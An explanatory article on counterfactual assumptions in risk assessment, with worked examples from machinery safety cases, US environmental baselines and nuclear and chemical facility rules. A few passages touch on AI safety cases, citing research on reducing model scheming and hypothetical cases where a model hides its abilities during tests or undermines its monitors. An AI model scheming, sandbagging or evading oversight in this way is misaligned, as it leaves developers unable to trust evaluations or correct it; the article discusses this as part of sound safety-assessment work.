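# Counterfactual assumptions in AI safety cases: assessing risk with safeguards removed

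## Safety cases and the risk with a safeguard assumed absent

A safety case sets out the reasoning and evidence for believing that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. A developer usually prepares one before a major decision, such as whether to build a plant or release a product. A reviewer looks for weak points, and a regulator or board of directors decides. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, date the formal introduction of safety cases to 1965, in the British nuclear industry. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, explain why other industries followed. Engineers in energy, petrochemicals and transport had traditionally shown safety by following fixed design rules, but after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that the rules gave companies little reason to examine their systems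 as a whole. Adapting the method to the most capable AI models has attracted considerable interest since 2024. Buhl and colleagues concede that little empirical evidence shows safety cases work, though most practitioners think they do.

Parts of a safety case are often about hypothetical situations. To decide how reliable a machine's protection must be, an engineer works out what would happen to the operators without it, although nobody intends to run the machine that way. An AI developer tests a model with its content filter off, although every customer will use it with the filter on. A counterfactual assumption is a premise that the assessor adopts although it is false of the actual system or not known to be true of it. "Safeguard" here means anything that people add to prevent or limit harm, such as a steel barrier, a procedure, a filter or a law.

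### The parts of a safety case

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British engineering body, sets out rules for drawing such arguments as diagrams in its *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). The standard's worked example is a factory press.

The objective defines what "safe enough" means. For the press, the objective is that operators can use the machine in one named factory at acceptable risk. An objective can also be numerical. In a sketch of a safety case for an AI system, Buhl and colleagues call the risk unacceptable if the yearly chance of an event that kills 1,000 or more people is one in ten million or higher.

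The argument breaks the objective into smaller claims that together imply it. The press is acceptably safe if its designers have dealt with every operating hazard they identified and have complied with the applicable regulations. One hazard is that the drive machinery could trap an operator's hands. The claim that the designers have dealt with this hazard rests on two others, that a safety cage surrounds the motor, clutch and drive belts, and that the press halts if anyone tampers with the cage.

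Evidence supports the rest of the safety case, and here it is an inspection report on the cage. Scope is the range of conditions under which the case holds, here the design, the factory, the way of working, and the author's assumptions. The burden of proof lies with the author throughout, since the reviewer starts by presuming that the system is unsafe.

### Writing an assumption down

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York devised in the early 1990s, has six core elements. A goal is a claim, a strategy describes how smaller claims support a larger one, and a solution refers to an item of evidence. The other three elements tell the reader on what basis the author is speaking:

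- A **context** element supplies background or a definition, such as the list of hazards that the phrase "all identified hazards" refers to. It applies to the whole argument beneath it, and nothing there should contradict its link to the claim.
- An **assumption** is, in SCSC's words, an "intentionally unsubstantiated statement". The author asserts it as true and offers no support for it. An example is "all credible hazards have been identified". It too applies to everything beneath it.
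- A **justification** gives the reason for a claim or a strategy, for example that an industry standard permits the approach. It leaves the meaning of the claim alone and applies only at the point where the author attaches it.

None of these is an obvious place for a premise that everybody knows to be false. An author who writes "the press has no cage" as an assumption at the top of the diagram asserts it as true for the whole argument, and so contradicts the claim a few levels down that a cage surrounds the drive belts.

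Context elements look more promising, but Graydon (2014), in *Towards a Clearer Understanding of Context*, shows that engineers can read them in several ways. One reader may treat an element that says "press without cage" as a claim about the press on the factory floor. That claim is false, and false premises undermine conclusions. Another may think it only names the imaginary press under discussion, and a name is neither true nor false. A third may read it as a pointer to a reference document, and then nobody can say how it affects the argument. Two competent reviewers could therefore approve the same diagram but disagree about what it means.

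It seems cleaner to put the condition in the goal itself, as in "if the press ran without its cage and its tamper stop, an operator would crush a hand about once every two years". This is a conditional claim about the real press. Evidence can support it, and nothing else in the diagram contradicts it. A justification can then give the reason for considering an unprotected press, and a separate goal can state what follows for the press that people will actually use.

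### Unmitigated, residual and marginal risk

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), a draft revision of the international standard on machine design, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The figures that follow are invented and, to keep the arithmetic simple, vary only the frequency of harm, with the severity fixed at one crushed hand.

With neither cage nor tamper stop, the new press would injure someone once every two years, or 0.5 times a year. With both fitted, the drive belts are out of reach except during the 1% of running time when somebody has removed the cage and defeated the stop. That gives 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 injuries a year, or one every two hundred years. The old press, which the factory is about to scrap, had a worse guard and injured someone once every fifty years, or 0.02 times a year.

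| Kind of risk | What the assessor looks at | Crushed hands per year |
|---|---|---|
| Unmitigated | New press, cage and stop assumed absent | 0.5 |
| Residual | New press, cage and stop in place | 0.005 |
| Marginal | New press as used, minus the old press | 0.005 − 0.02 = −0.015 |

Unmitigated risk is also called inherent, initial or gross risk. It depends on which safeguards the assessor assumes are absent, so a figure means very little without a list of them.

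Residual risk is the risk that remains when the safeguards are in place and working as well as the evidence supports. ISO distinguishes the risk that remains after the designer's measures from the risk that remains after both the designer's and the user's measures. The manufacturer of the press and the factory that trains its operators can therefore correctly quote different residual risks for the same machine.

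Feakins and colleagues apply this vocabulary to AI. They cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which a training method cut the rate of scheming (a model's covert pursuit of aims its developers did not intend) from over 10% to under 1%. They suggest that the remaining scheming may be residual risk that the developer accepts. These percentages measure only how often the behaviour occurs, and risk also depends on how much harm it would cause.

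Marginal risk depends on the baseline, which is the state of the world the assessor compares the system with. The new press causes fewer hand injuries than the old one, but it adds 0.005 injuries a year compared with a factory that buys its parts in and runs no press. Some industries set comparative objectives. Buhl and colleagues mention the common requirement that a self-driving car be at least as safe as a human driver. For an AI model, the baseline may be a world that already contains competitors' models, which creates further difficulties.

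### Three uses of the figure without the safeguard

An assessor may use the 0.5 to decide how much protection the press needs, to find out how much a particular safeguard contributes, or to judge what would happen if the factory lost that safeguard.

**How much protection is needed.** If the factory will tolerate 0.01 injuries a year, protection has to cut the unmitigated risk by a factor of at least fifty. Designers of machine controls follow the same reasoning without estimating an injury rate. IFA (2017), the research institute of the German accident insurers, describes a decision tree that asks whether the injury would be irreversible, whether the operator is often in the danger zone (for instance, more than once every fifteen minutes), and whether the operator could still get out of the way (say, because the machine moves slowly). The answers determine the required "Performance Level",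 from *a* to *e*. Level *a* allows the protective function a chance of dangerous failure between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 per hour, and level *e* allows between one in 100 million and one in 10 million. The designer then builds the function, calculates the level it achieves, and revises the design if that falls short.

IDEC, a manufacturer of industrial controls, explains that the assessor estimates risk by assuming a dangerous failure in a control system that has not yet been built, with guards and other protective measures properly in place. The counterfactual therefore removes only one safeguard. At the design stage the assumption is barely false, because the control system exists only as a drawing. It becomes false once the system is installed, but the figure stays in the file. Feakins and colleagues insist that a safety case should accompany a system from the start of development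 to decommissioning, so people will still be reading that figure long after it has stopped describing the actual machine.

To measure how much a safeguard contributes, the assessor needs two risk estimates that differ only in that safeguard. The unmitigated risk is not enough, because it leaves the cage out and would still be 0.5 injuries a year if the cage were made of cardboard. Suppose that without the tamper stop, operators would leave the cage off for 10% of running time to clear jams faster. The press would then cause 0.05 injuries a year, compared with 0.005 with the stop, so the stop reduces the risk by 0.045 injuries a year.

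The same subtraction cannot isolate the effect of the cage. If the cage is assumed absent but the stop still works, the press does not run, so injuries and production both fall to zero. The assessor had to remove both safeguards to arrive at 0.5, so the drop from 0.5 to 0.005 is the combined effect of the cage and the stop. A manager who credited all of it to the cage might conclude that the stop was dispensable and remove it, which would increase injuries tenfold.

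The risk when a cage is actually lost can be well above or well below the unmitigated figure, because it depends on why the cage was lost, how long it is missing and how people react. An unmitigated rate of 0.5 injuries a year, spread evenly over 250 working days, gives about a one in a thousand chance of injury in a half-day without the cage. That even spread is doubtful. Operators who had always worked on a bare press might have learned to keep their hands back, whereas operators who lose a cage one afternoon have habits that rely on it. Whoever removed it probably did so to reach inside, which also raises the risk. But a supervisor may notice within minutes and stop the work.

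All three uses differ from a forecast. To forecast injuries, the assessor has to weight each state of the press by how long it lasts:

expected injuries = (share of time unprotected × rate unprotected) + (share of time protected × rate protected)

With the invented figures, this is 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0 = 0.005, which is the residual risk again. Reading the 0.5 as a prediction overstates the danger a hundredfold. The opposite mistake is to conclude from the 0.005 that the press is inherently harmless and cut back on the inspections that keep the unprotected share at 1%.

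### False by design or merely uncertain

In a safety case for an AI model, the assessor might make one estimate assuming that a filter is off and another assuming that it works. The two assumptions need quite different checks.

It is uncertain whether the filter works. Buhl and colleagues use a similar assumption, that a safeguard resists jailbreaking (users tricking a model into doing what its developer has trained it to refuse), as an example of what belongs in the scope of a safety case. Such an assumption may well be true, and it can be tested. Testers can attack the safeguard before release, and after release the developer can compare its actual success rate with the estimate, as Buhl and colleagues recommend. If the assumption is wrong, any conclusion that depends on it loses its support.

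The assessor assumes that the filter is off while knowing that it is on in the released model, so pointing out that it is on does not refute the assessment. The assessment may still be flawed if the tested model differs from the released one in more than the filter, or if the assessor draws a conclusion about the released model that does not follow from the test.

Some assumptions look like deliberate fictions but may be true. In 2024 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published hypothetical sketches of safety cases in which the developers assume that their model can sabotage their work, for instance by hiding its abilities during tests or undermining the systems that monitor it. They assume this because they cannot rule it out, and they must then argue that their precautions would work anyway. If the model in fact lacks the ability, the developers have spent effort on unnecessary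 precautions, which is a much less serious mistake than trusting a filter that fails.

Assuming a safeguard is absent does not always err on the side of caution in the same way. For example, the press does not run when its cage is removed.

Assuming something known to be false often requires further assumptions that are uncertain. The figure of 0.5 depends on operators of an unprotected press working at the same pace and reaching in as often as they do now. Nobody can check this on the press itself, which never runs that way, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere, perhaps from accident records for older machines without cages. If the evidence does not fully support the claim, SCSC tells authors to weaken the claim and then revisit every claim above it. The factory might be able to defend only "no more than one injury a year". With a tolerable level of 0.01, the protection would then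 have to cut the risk by a factor of 100 instead of 50.

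## Choosing the baseline in environmental assessment

Whether the new press in the factory example reduces injuries or adds to them depends on the baseline. Agencies that assess the environmental effects of mines, refineries and railways face the same problem with more at stake. Many environmental laws require the agency to carry out a long study if the predicted effect is large enough, so a developer can sometimes avoid the study by shifting the baseline. Opponents of a project know this too, and courts have been ruling on baselines for decades.

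### One paper mill, four baselines

Suppose a paper mill emits 60 tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year. It has a scrubber, a device that washes most of the gas out of the flue, and would emit 300 tonnes without it. The mill's permit allows 100. The owner applies to add a production line whose boiler would emit 50 tonnes. An old boiler that emits 20 tonnes is due to close before the new line would open, whether or not the application succeeds. If the line goes ahead, the mill will emit 60 − 20 + 50 = 90 tonnes in the line's first year.

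The existing conditions are the state of the environment when the assessment begins, here 60 tonnes. Against this baseline, the project's reported effect is an increase of 30 tonnes. The baseline is attractive because anyone can check it with instruments. But using it credits the new line with the closure of the old boiler, which would have happened anyway.

The future without the project is what the assessor expects to happen if the agency refuses permission. In this case, the old boiler closes and emissions fall to 40 tonnes, to which the new line would add 50. This comparison isolates the effect of the decision, which is usually what the decision-maker wants to know. But it depends on a forecast that nobody could disprove by measurement. An owner who persuaded the agency that the existing lines were about to double their output would report a much smaller proportional change.

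A third baseline is the most that existing permits allow, which here is 100 tonnes. Against that baseline, the enlarged mill looks like an improvement of 10 tonnes. The owner can argue that a regulator has already reviewed the 100-tonne figure and that the mill could lawfully emit that much tomorrow, but the mill has never done so.

The last candidate is no protective action, meaning no clean-up, control or restriction. It is the environmental counterpart of unmitigated risk. For the mill, this baseline is 300 tonnes, which gives an apparent saving of 210 tonnes. It would be useful for deciding whether the mill needed a scrubber, but it makes little sense for assessing a new production line, because nobody is proposing to remove the scrubber.

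| Baseline | Baseline emissions (tonnes a year) | Reported effect of the new line |
|---|---|---|
| Existing conditions | 60 | 90 − 60 = +30 |
| Future without the project | 40 | 90 − 40 = +50 |
| Most that permits allow | 100 | 90 − 100 = −10 |
| No protective action | 300 | 90 − 300 = −210 |

If the agency must order a full study for any increase of 40 tonnes or more, only the second baseline triggers one, although people downwind are exposed to the same 90 tonnes in every row.

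### "No action" in United States federal assessment

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which became law on January 1, 1970, requires US federal agencies to write a detailed statement before any major action that would significantly affect the environment. The law is procedural, so it does not prevent an agency from building a dam that it has concluded will ruin a river, provided the agency has considered the damage and told the public.

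These statements compare the proposal with alternatives, traditionally including "no action". The classic explanation of that term is in *Forty Most Asked Questions Concerning CEQ's National Environmental Policy Act Regulations* (1981), a memorandum from the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that advises the President on NEPA. The memorandum gives the term two readings.

When an agency updates a plan for land it already manages, "no action" means that the current management continues. The Council thought that an alternative with no management at all would be "a useless academic exercise". When somebody proposes a new project, "no action" means that the project does not happen. For the paper mill, this second meaning gives a baseline of 40 tonnes, the future without the project. The first meaning gives something close to existing conditions, although the land can change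 while the plan stays the same.

The Council also wanted agencies to include other people's predictable reactions in the "no action" alternative. If refusing permission for a railway to a facility would lead to a new road and more lorries, that alternative should include them. The Council wanted the analysis even where a court or Congress had ordered the agency to act, which made "no action" a counterfactual that the law ruled out. The comparison would still show how large the effects of the other options were, and Congress might read it and change the order.

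The two readings conflict when an existing activity needs new approval. In *American Rivers v. FERC* (2000), conservation groups challenged new licences for two hydroelectric projects on the McKenzie River in Oregon. They wanted the regulator to assess the licences against the river as it would have been if nobody had built the projects. The federal appeals court accepted the river with the projects in place as the baseline. *The Baseline Bar* (Ahmad, 2017) quotes the court's remark that a baseline is "not an independent legal requirement, but rather, a practical requirement".

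Under the court's baseline, a new licence that continues the old terms exactly has a measured effect on the river of about zero, however much damage the dam does each year. But the groups' baseline doesn't match what refusing the licence would have produced either, because an unlicensed dam stays in the river until somebody pays to remove it.

Ahmad, who writes openly as an advocate, wants the "no action" alternative to carry more weight. She wants agencies to measure water, air, soil and climate effects in detail under that alternative, and to stop or delay a project that fails specified environmental, social and economic measures. Agencies would then use the baseline both to measure how much a project changes and to decide how much change to accept, and the second use needs its own justification.

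A dispute in Washington State, whose environmental law is modelled on NEPA, shows how existing conditions can be a misleading baseline when the law is about to change them. In 2017, a fish farm owned by Cooke Aquaculture collapsed in Puget Sound and released more than 200,000 Atlantic salmon. The state legislature then ordered a phase-out of farming non-native fish. The Department of Fish and Wildlife gave Cooke a permit to raise steelhead, a native species, at its remaining farms. Knutsen, Bruden and Ressler, writing for four environmental groups in *Appellants' Opening Brief* (2021), argued that the department had compared steelhead farming with Atlantic salmon farming that would continue if it refused the permit. They called that baseline fictitious because the phase-out was ending salmon farming anyway, and argued that the department should have used the conditions that would exist without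 the permit. The state's supreme court upheld the permit in 2022.

### Federal coal and oil leases

The argument about "no action" has been particularly sharp where the federal government leases land for coal, oil and gas. Ahmad reports that the Bureau of Land Management, which runs much of this leasing, has published examples of both readings. One is to keep applying the existing land-use plan, and the other is to reject an application.

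If the existing plan already opens an area to coal mining, "no action" on a new plan means that leasing continues. To see a future without new coal leases, readers need a separate alternative in which leasing stops, and the agency may not have written one. A federal court in Montana ruled in 2018 that the Bureau of Land Management should have considered making less coal available in its plans for the Powder River Basin, the country's largest coal-producing region. In 2022 the court faulted the revised plans for leaving out an alternative with no leasing.

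For a single lease, "no action" means no lease, and the dispute moves to what buyers would do next. Suppose the regulator refuses the paper mill's new line, and a rival mill emits 50 tonnes filling the same orders. Emissions without the project are then 40 + 50 = 90 tonnes, the same as with it, so the project has no effect on total emissions. If the rival's boilers are dirtier and it emits 60 tonnes, refusal raises total emissions by 10 tonnes.

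The Bureau made the first of these arguments for four coal leases in Wyoming. It assumed that if it refused them, other mines would supply the same amount of coal, so national carbon emissions would not change. In *WildEarth Guardians v. Bureau of Land Management* (2017), a federal appeals court held that the assumption was irrational and unsupported by the record. Taking a large supply off the market should raise the price of coal, and power stations burn less coal when the price is higher.

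Another agency made the second argument for the Liberty oil project off Alaska. It calculated that drilling would lead to lower emissions than not drilling, because without the project, oil from elsewhere would replace Liberty's. But its model left out the change in oil consumption abroad. In 2020 a different appeals court threw out the approval, partly for that reason.

Substitution still matters under both rulings. The Council's example of the railway and the road rests on the same idea, and it would be odd to assume that buyers who lose one supplier simply do without. It is harder to say how much they would replace. If the rival mill picks up 60% of the lost orders with equally clean boilers, it emits 30 tonnes, the future without the project becomes 70 tonnes, and the new line's effect is an increase of 20 tonnes. That increase could be anywhere from 0 to 50 tonnes depending on the percentage,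 which is a claim about the market.

### What remains after the 2025 removal

The Council's 1978 regulations required every federal agency to include a "no action" alternative. The Council removed all of these regulations with effect from 11 April 2025 and confirmed this in its *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026). President Trump had revoked President Carter's order to write the regulations, and the Council concluded that without that order NEPA gave it no power to bind other agencies, a reason unrelated to baselines. It received about 108,000 submissions, most of them form letters, and changed nothing in response. The Council has also withdrawn the 1981 memorandum with the two readings.

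The requirement survives in a reduced form because Congress amended NEPA itself in 2023. In *Implementation of the National Environmental Policy Act*, her guidance as the Council's chairman, Scarlett (2025) writes that an environmental impact statement must still cover a reasonable range of alternatives, including, for a "no action" alternative, "any negative environmental impacts of not implementing the proposed agency action".

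That wording is lopsided because it covers the harm that may follow from refusing a project, such as the lorries on the new road, but not the benefits, such as the 50 tonnes that the paper mill would not emit. An agency must already report the project's effects, so this information may appear elsewhere in the statement. The amendment also requires alternatives to be feasible and to meet the purpose of the proposal. Refusing to build a railway does not meet the purpose of building one, so it is not obvious how this requirement fits with the part about refusing a project.

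The statute does not define "no action", so each agency now largely chooses between the two readings for a continuing activity. The Interior Department, which includes the Bureau of Land Management, has moved most of its procedures from its regulations to a handbook, according to WilmerHale's *Department of the Interior Finalizes NEPA Procedures* (2026). Scarlett recommends handbooks partly because agencies can revise them faster than regulations. She also suggests that agencies consider voluntarily relying on the old regulations to finish reviews already under way.

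Courts will probably now review these choices less closely. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), a case about a railway in Utah, the Supreme Court told lower courts to defer substantially to agencies on the scope and detail of their analysis. It also held that agencies need not study the effects of separate projects, including those that a third party would have to start. The road in the Council's old example is such a project, so an agency can presumably still include it, but probably no one can now force it to. The 2017 and 2020 leasing decisions may also now be weaker precedents, although an agency must still explain an irrational assumption.

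### Permitted levels and distant futures in California

California has much more definite rules about baselines under its own statute, the California Environmental Quality Act. Most of them come from two decisions by the state's supreme court.

*Communities for a Better Environment v. South Coast Air Quality Management District* (2010) was about an oil refinery in the Los Angeles area. ConocoPhillips wanted to make diesel with very little sulphur, which required more steam from its existing boilers. The resulting increase in nitrogen oxide emissions was several times the 55 pounds a day that the local air regulator normally treated as significant. But the regulator used the maximum allowed by the boilers' permits as its baseline. Since the boilers would stay within their permits, it counted the extra emissions as part of the existing situation and approved the project without a full environmental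 report.

The court held that the regulator should have compared the project with actual conditions. In normal operation, a boiler ran at its permitted maximum only when others were shut down or running lower. Adding up the maximum for every boiler therefore described conditions that did not occur, and a comparison with them could only mislead the public. ConocoPhillips argued that its permits gave it a right to emit up to the limit, but the court answered that studying a project's effects does not take a permit away.

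Because a refinery's output rises and falls, the judges let the regulator choose a reasonable way to measure actual emissions over time, rather than requiring a measurement at a single moment, as long as it had substantial evidence for the choice. In the mill example, the decision rules out a baseline of 100 tonnes but would allow an average of several recent years in place of 60.

*Neighbors for Smart Rail v. Exposition Metro Line Construction Authority* (2013) dealt with the opposite problem, a baseline too far in the future. The authority was planning a light-rail line from Culver City to Santa Monica. It measured the line's effects on traffic and air quality against conditions forecast for 2030, not against existing conditions. It had a reasonable motive, since the line was meant to serve a growing city for decades. But a comparison with 2030 alone leaves out the effects during roughly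 the first fifteen years of operation, such as traffic delays at a level crossing for the people living there when it opens.

The court ruled that an agency may leave out a comparison with existing conditions only if it shows that the comparison would mislead readers or give them no useful information. The authority had not shown this, but it still won because the court found no sign that including the comparison would have given the public or officials substantially different information. Some justices would have accepted the 2030 baseline outright, while Justice Liu thought the omission was serious enough to set the report aside.

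An agency can adjust its description of existing conditions to include a major change that will happen before the project is in place. The court's example was an office building next to a taller tower already under construction. An assessor studying how the offices will affect sunlight may reasonably count the tower as part of existing conditions. The closure of the old boiler at the paper mill is a similar change.

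California wrote these holdings into its guidelines in 2018. An agency should generally start from existing conditions, and it may add a future baseline based on reliable projections. It may use a future beyond the opening date as the only baseline if it makes the showing the court required in 2013. It may not use conditions that a permit allows but that have never occurred. The guidelines also separate the baseline from the "no project" alternative, which describes what would probably happen if the agency refused permission. The mill's report could therefore use 60 tonnes to judge whether the effect is significant and 40 tonnes to compare the choices. That seems better than using one number for both purposes.

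### The Superfund baseline risk assessment

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) runs Superfund, the federal programme for cleaning up hazardous waste sites, under a 1980 law. Superfund assessors do use the last row of the table. EPA's rule, the National Contingency Plan, requires the agency in charge of a site to carry out a "baseline risk assessment" before choosing a remedy. The assessment must "characterize the current and potential threats to human health and the environment" from the contamination.

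The counterfactual is explicit in EPA's *Risk Assessment Guidance for Superfund* (1989), which defines the baseline risk assessment as an analysis of health effects "in the absence of any actions to control or mitigate these releases". In the preamble to the current rule, issued in 1990, EPA explained that the assessment also leaves out institutional controls, which are protections that depend on people continuing to act, such as a ban on drilling wells.

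EPA leaves institutional controls, such as bans on wells, out of the baseline assessment because that assessment helps decide whether a site needs any action. Suppose solvent has leaked into the groundwater under an old factory, and anyone who drank the water for years would face an added lifetime cancer risk of 5 in 10,000. Nobody drinks it, because the county has banned wells there. An assessor who counts the ban will report a risk of about zero. EPA's 1991 guidance says that a site with a cancer risk below 1 in 10,000 generally does not warrant action, so the agency might do nothing more, without anyone having decided whether the ban was adequate or how it compared with pumping out and treating the water. EPA therefore treats institutional controls as a limited form of action and judges them alongside the other remedies.

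Critics object that the result describes exposures nobody has. In the example, no one faces the 5 in 10,000 risk, and a newspaper that multiplied it by the town's population would be reporting cancers that the actual exposures would not cause. Critics also object to the expense, because a company may have to pay for a much more thorough clean-up if an assessor supposes that families will one day live and dig wells on land where only forklift drivers now work.

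EPA's baseline assessment covers both present and future uses of the land, so a reader can see which risks already exist. It uses a "reasonable maximum exposure", the highest exposure that the assessor can reasonably expect at the site, so it is not supposed to combine one extreme assumption with another. In 1990, EPA said that assessors did not have to assume future housing, and that the assumption might be unjustified where housing was unlikely. In 1995, it told them to talk to local officials and residents and then concentrate on the land uses they could reasonably anticipate.

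These answers handle the case of the imaginary family on the industrial estate well, but the groundwater figure is still conditional. It is the risk to a person who drinks the water if nobody stops them from drinking it, and EPA does not need it to be a forecast.

EPA's 1995 instructions leave the boundary between a site's setting and its remedy unclear in some cases. Assessors may consider zoning when deciding whether anyone is likely to live on the site, but they must ignore a ban on wells imposed because of the contamination. EPA treats the zoning as part of the setting and the ban as part of the remedy, although a county can repeal either. If the council zoned the land for industry because it knew about the contamination, it is hard to say whether the zoning is part of the setting or the remedy.

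## What counts as a safeguard to be removed

Every estimate of unmitigated risk requires the assessor to decide which features belong to the system and which were added for protection. A feature that stays in place when the safeguards are assumed absent is called an initial condition. At a Superfund site, for example, an assessor may count the zoning but must ignore the ban on wells. The factory press without its cage and tamper stop still had a steel frame that would catch a broken tool, and it still ran at a certain speed. The frame has to stay, because without it there would be no press to assess. But an engineer could assume a slower press, get a figure below 0.5 injuries a year, and defend it by calling the low speed part of the design.

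### The Department of Energy's rules for nuclear facilities

The fullest rules on this come from the US Department of Energy, whose contractors make plutonium parts for nuclear weapons and store radioactive waste. Its *Preparation of Nonreactor Nuclear Facility Documented Safety Analysis* (DOE-STD-3009-2014) sets out how a contractor writes the equivalent of a safety case for a nuclear facility other than a reactor.

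The contractor analyses each serious accident twice. In the unmitigated analysis, it assumes that the safety controls do not work and estimates the harm to workers in the building, to a worker 100 metres away and to a hypothetical member of the public, usually at the site boundary. The result determines which controls the facility needs. In the mitigated analysis, the contractor includes the chosen controls and checks that they are good enough.

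The unmitigated analysis leaves out:

- active controls, such as sprinklers or fans that draw air through filters
- passive controls that reduce how much material escapes from the building, such as building filters
- anything operators might do to interrupt the accident
- most administrative controls, meaning rules, procedures and safety programmes.

The contractor may keep other passive features in the analysis if it shows that the accident does not affect them or that they would survive it. If one tank ruptures, the contractor need not assume that undamaged tanks nearby rupture too. If a container falls and the impact is too weak to break it, the contents stay inside. The Department of Energy adds that if a facility has a permanent cushioned floor, calculating the effects of a fall onto an unyielding one is not meaningful.

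The contractor also generally estimates the frequency of an unmitigated accident as that of the event that starts it, with no allowance for controls that might stop the accident from developing. If an earthquake could cause a fire, the contractor assumes that the fire is as frequent as the earthquake. It generally assumes that an accident caused by human error happens more than once a century, unless it can justify a lower figure.

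Anything the analysis still assumes must be protected. If the contractor assumes that a wall survives a fire, and the wall prevents serious harm, the wall becomes a formal design feature, so nobody can cut a doorway through it without reopening the safety analysis. If the facility drops the formal control on an initial condition, the contractor may no longer assume it. This seems to be the most useful rule in the standard, because without it a contractor could rely on the wall to justify leaving out sprinklers and later remove the wall.

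### A public dose of 40 rem

Suppose a fire breaks out in a store that holds 200 kg of radioactive powder. To find how much breathable material gets out, the contractor multiplies five factors:

- the amount of material the accident could reach
- the fraction that the fire actually affects
- the fraction of that which becomes airborne
- the fraction of the airborne material that is fine enough to inhale
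- the fraction that escapes from the building, called the leak path factor.

With invented figures, the calculation is

200 kg × 1 × 0.002 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.2 kg

The counterfactual assumption is in the last factor, the leak path factor. The standard sets it to 1 in the unmitigated analysis, so all the airborne, breathable material leaves the building. If each gram gives the person at the boundary 0.2 rem, a unit of radiation dose, the total is 200 × 0.2 = 40 rem. For comparison, the Department of Energy puts the average dose from natural background radiation in the United States at about 0.36 rem a year.

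The Department's guideline for the public is 25 rem. Since 40 rem is above that, the contractor must provide at least one "safety class" control, a category reserved for controls that protect the public from radiation. Between 5 and 25 rem, the contractor should consider such a control and explain its decision. The Department uses the 25 rem figure only to decide which controls a facility needs, and neither expects nor permits anyone to receive that dose.

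Suppose the contractor chooses a ventilation system with a filter that removes 99.9% of the particles. The Department of Energy's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for DOE-STD-3009-2014* (2026) gives the same percentage as an example and credits the filter with a thousandfold reduction. The leak path factor falls to 0.001, and the dose falls to 40 × 0.001 = 0.04 rem.

This figure depends on all the contaminated air going through the filter, which requires working fans. If 5% of the air leaked around the doors, the dose would be 0.05 × 40 + 0.95 × 0.04 = 2.04 rem, about fifty times as much. If the fans stopped, the contractor might have no basis for claiming any reduction. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board is a federal body that oversees safety at the Department's weapons sites. Its *Review of the Los Alamos Plutonium Facility Documented Safety Analysis* (2025) quotes the safety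 analysis for a plutonium building at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, in which the leak path factor stays at 1 if the ventilation is unavailable.

At Los Alamos, a draft analysis credits a set of controls with reducing the public dose in a post-earthquake fire from 257 rem to about 7 rem. The Department of Energy had planned to upgrade the ventilation so it would still filter air after a severe earthquake, but dropped the plan in 2022. The draft relies on the building's structure and, for the first time, on sprinklers that should survive the earthquake. The sprinklers would cool the fire, reducing the flow of hot air that carries particles out of the building.

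A filter's efficiency is fairly easy to establish, but the credit for the sprinklers comes from computer models of fires, open doors and weather. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's staff judged the overall set of controls adequate but found parts of the analysis not cautious enough or not fully justified.

### Limits on material and limits on fuel

The Department makes an exception for one kind of administrative control: a limit on the quantity of radioactive material may stay in the unmitigated analysis if the contractor formally designates it as a safety control. In the example, a limit of 100 kg instead of 200 kg would cut the unmitigated dose to 20 rem, and the contractor would no longer have to provide a safety class control.

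The standard makes no such exception for a limit on combustible material, such as wood and plastic. If such a limit would confine the fire to one room with 40 kg of powder, counting it would lower the calculated dose to 8 rem, but the standard forbids this. The different treatment looks odd at first, since a worker with a trolley can break either limit.

The Department of Energy explains that a limit on combustibles is not inherent to the facility and may distort the result. Counting it would also undermine the process of choosing controls, in which the contractor should prefer equipment to rules. Limits on hazardous material are an exception, partly because reducing the amount of that material is the Department's first priority. Analysts also have to assume some quantity of material to calculate a dose, whereas they can assume unlimited fuel for a fire because the worst case is clearly that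 the whole building burns. The exception is partly a matter of convention too, since the standard calls limits on material "a special case" that analysts have "historically" been allowed to count.

The contractor can still choose the limit on combustibles as a control and count it in the mitigated analysis. Walls that cannot burn may stay in the unmitigated analysis.

The distinction has caused trouble in practice. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2024) reported that the Los Alamos analysis then in force counted limits on combustibles in its unmitigated case. The analysis assumed that these limits would confine a fire to two lines of gloveboxes (sealed cabinets for handling plutonium) or to one laboratory room. The Board's staff pointed out that enough combustibles could accumulate for a fire to spread further.

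Los Alamos had written its analysis under the 1994 version of the standard, which was less clear about what to leave out. Only four of the roughly 60 existing facilities in the staff's survey had approved analyses under the 2014 version. The Department of Energy's order *Facility Safety* (5 August 2026) requires the 2014 version for specified new facilities.

### Chemical plants, cars and noisy workplaces

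EPA's rules for chemical plants leave more safeguards in place. A plant that holds enough of a listed toxic chemical must estimate a worst-case release for its risk management plan. According to EPA's *Must I anticipate a specific cause for the worst-case scenario*, the plant need not say what would cause the release. The plant assumes that it loses the largest quantity in any one vessel or pipe, and it may take into account rules that limit that quantity, as at the Department of Energy. For a toxic gas, the plant must assume that the whole quantity escapes within ten minutes, according to the regulation as reposted on the website CustomsMobile.

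The plant may count only passive mitigation, which EPA's *Double wall tanks and "passive mitigation"* defines as equipment that works "without human, mechanical, or other energy input". Containment walls and building enclosures qualify, but a tank's double wall does not, presumably because the scenario assumes that the tank has failed. A scrubber that removes chlorine from the air needs power, so the plant must leave it out. The plant also prepares a less extreme "alternative" scenario. EPA's *Active mitigation systems (e.g., scrubbers) and alternative release scenarios* allows it to count the scrubber there if the scrubber would survive whatever caused the release.

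For a container with 2,000 pounds of chlorine, the worst-case release rate is 200 pounds a minute. If the container is indoors, EPA's guidance on off-site consequences multiplies the rate by 0.55, which gives 110 pounds a minute. The Department of Energy would not allow this reduction in an unmitigated analysis, because it depends on the building holding back part of the release. Two engineers could therefore report different rates for the same container, even though both followed their rules correctly and described the result as a case without active protection.

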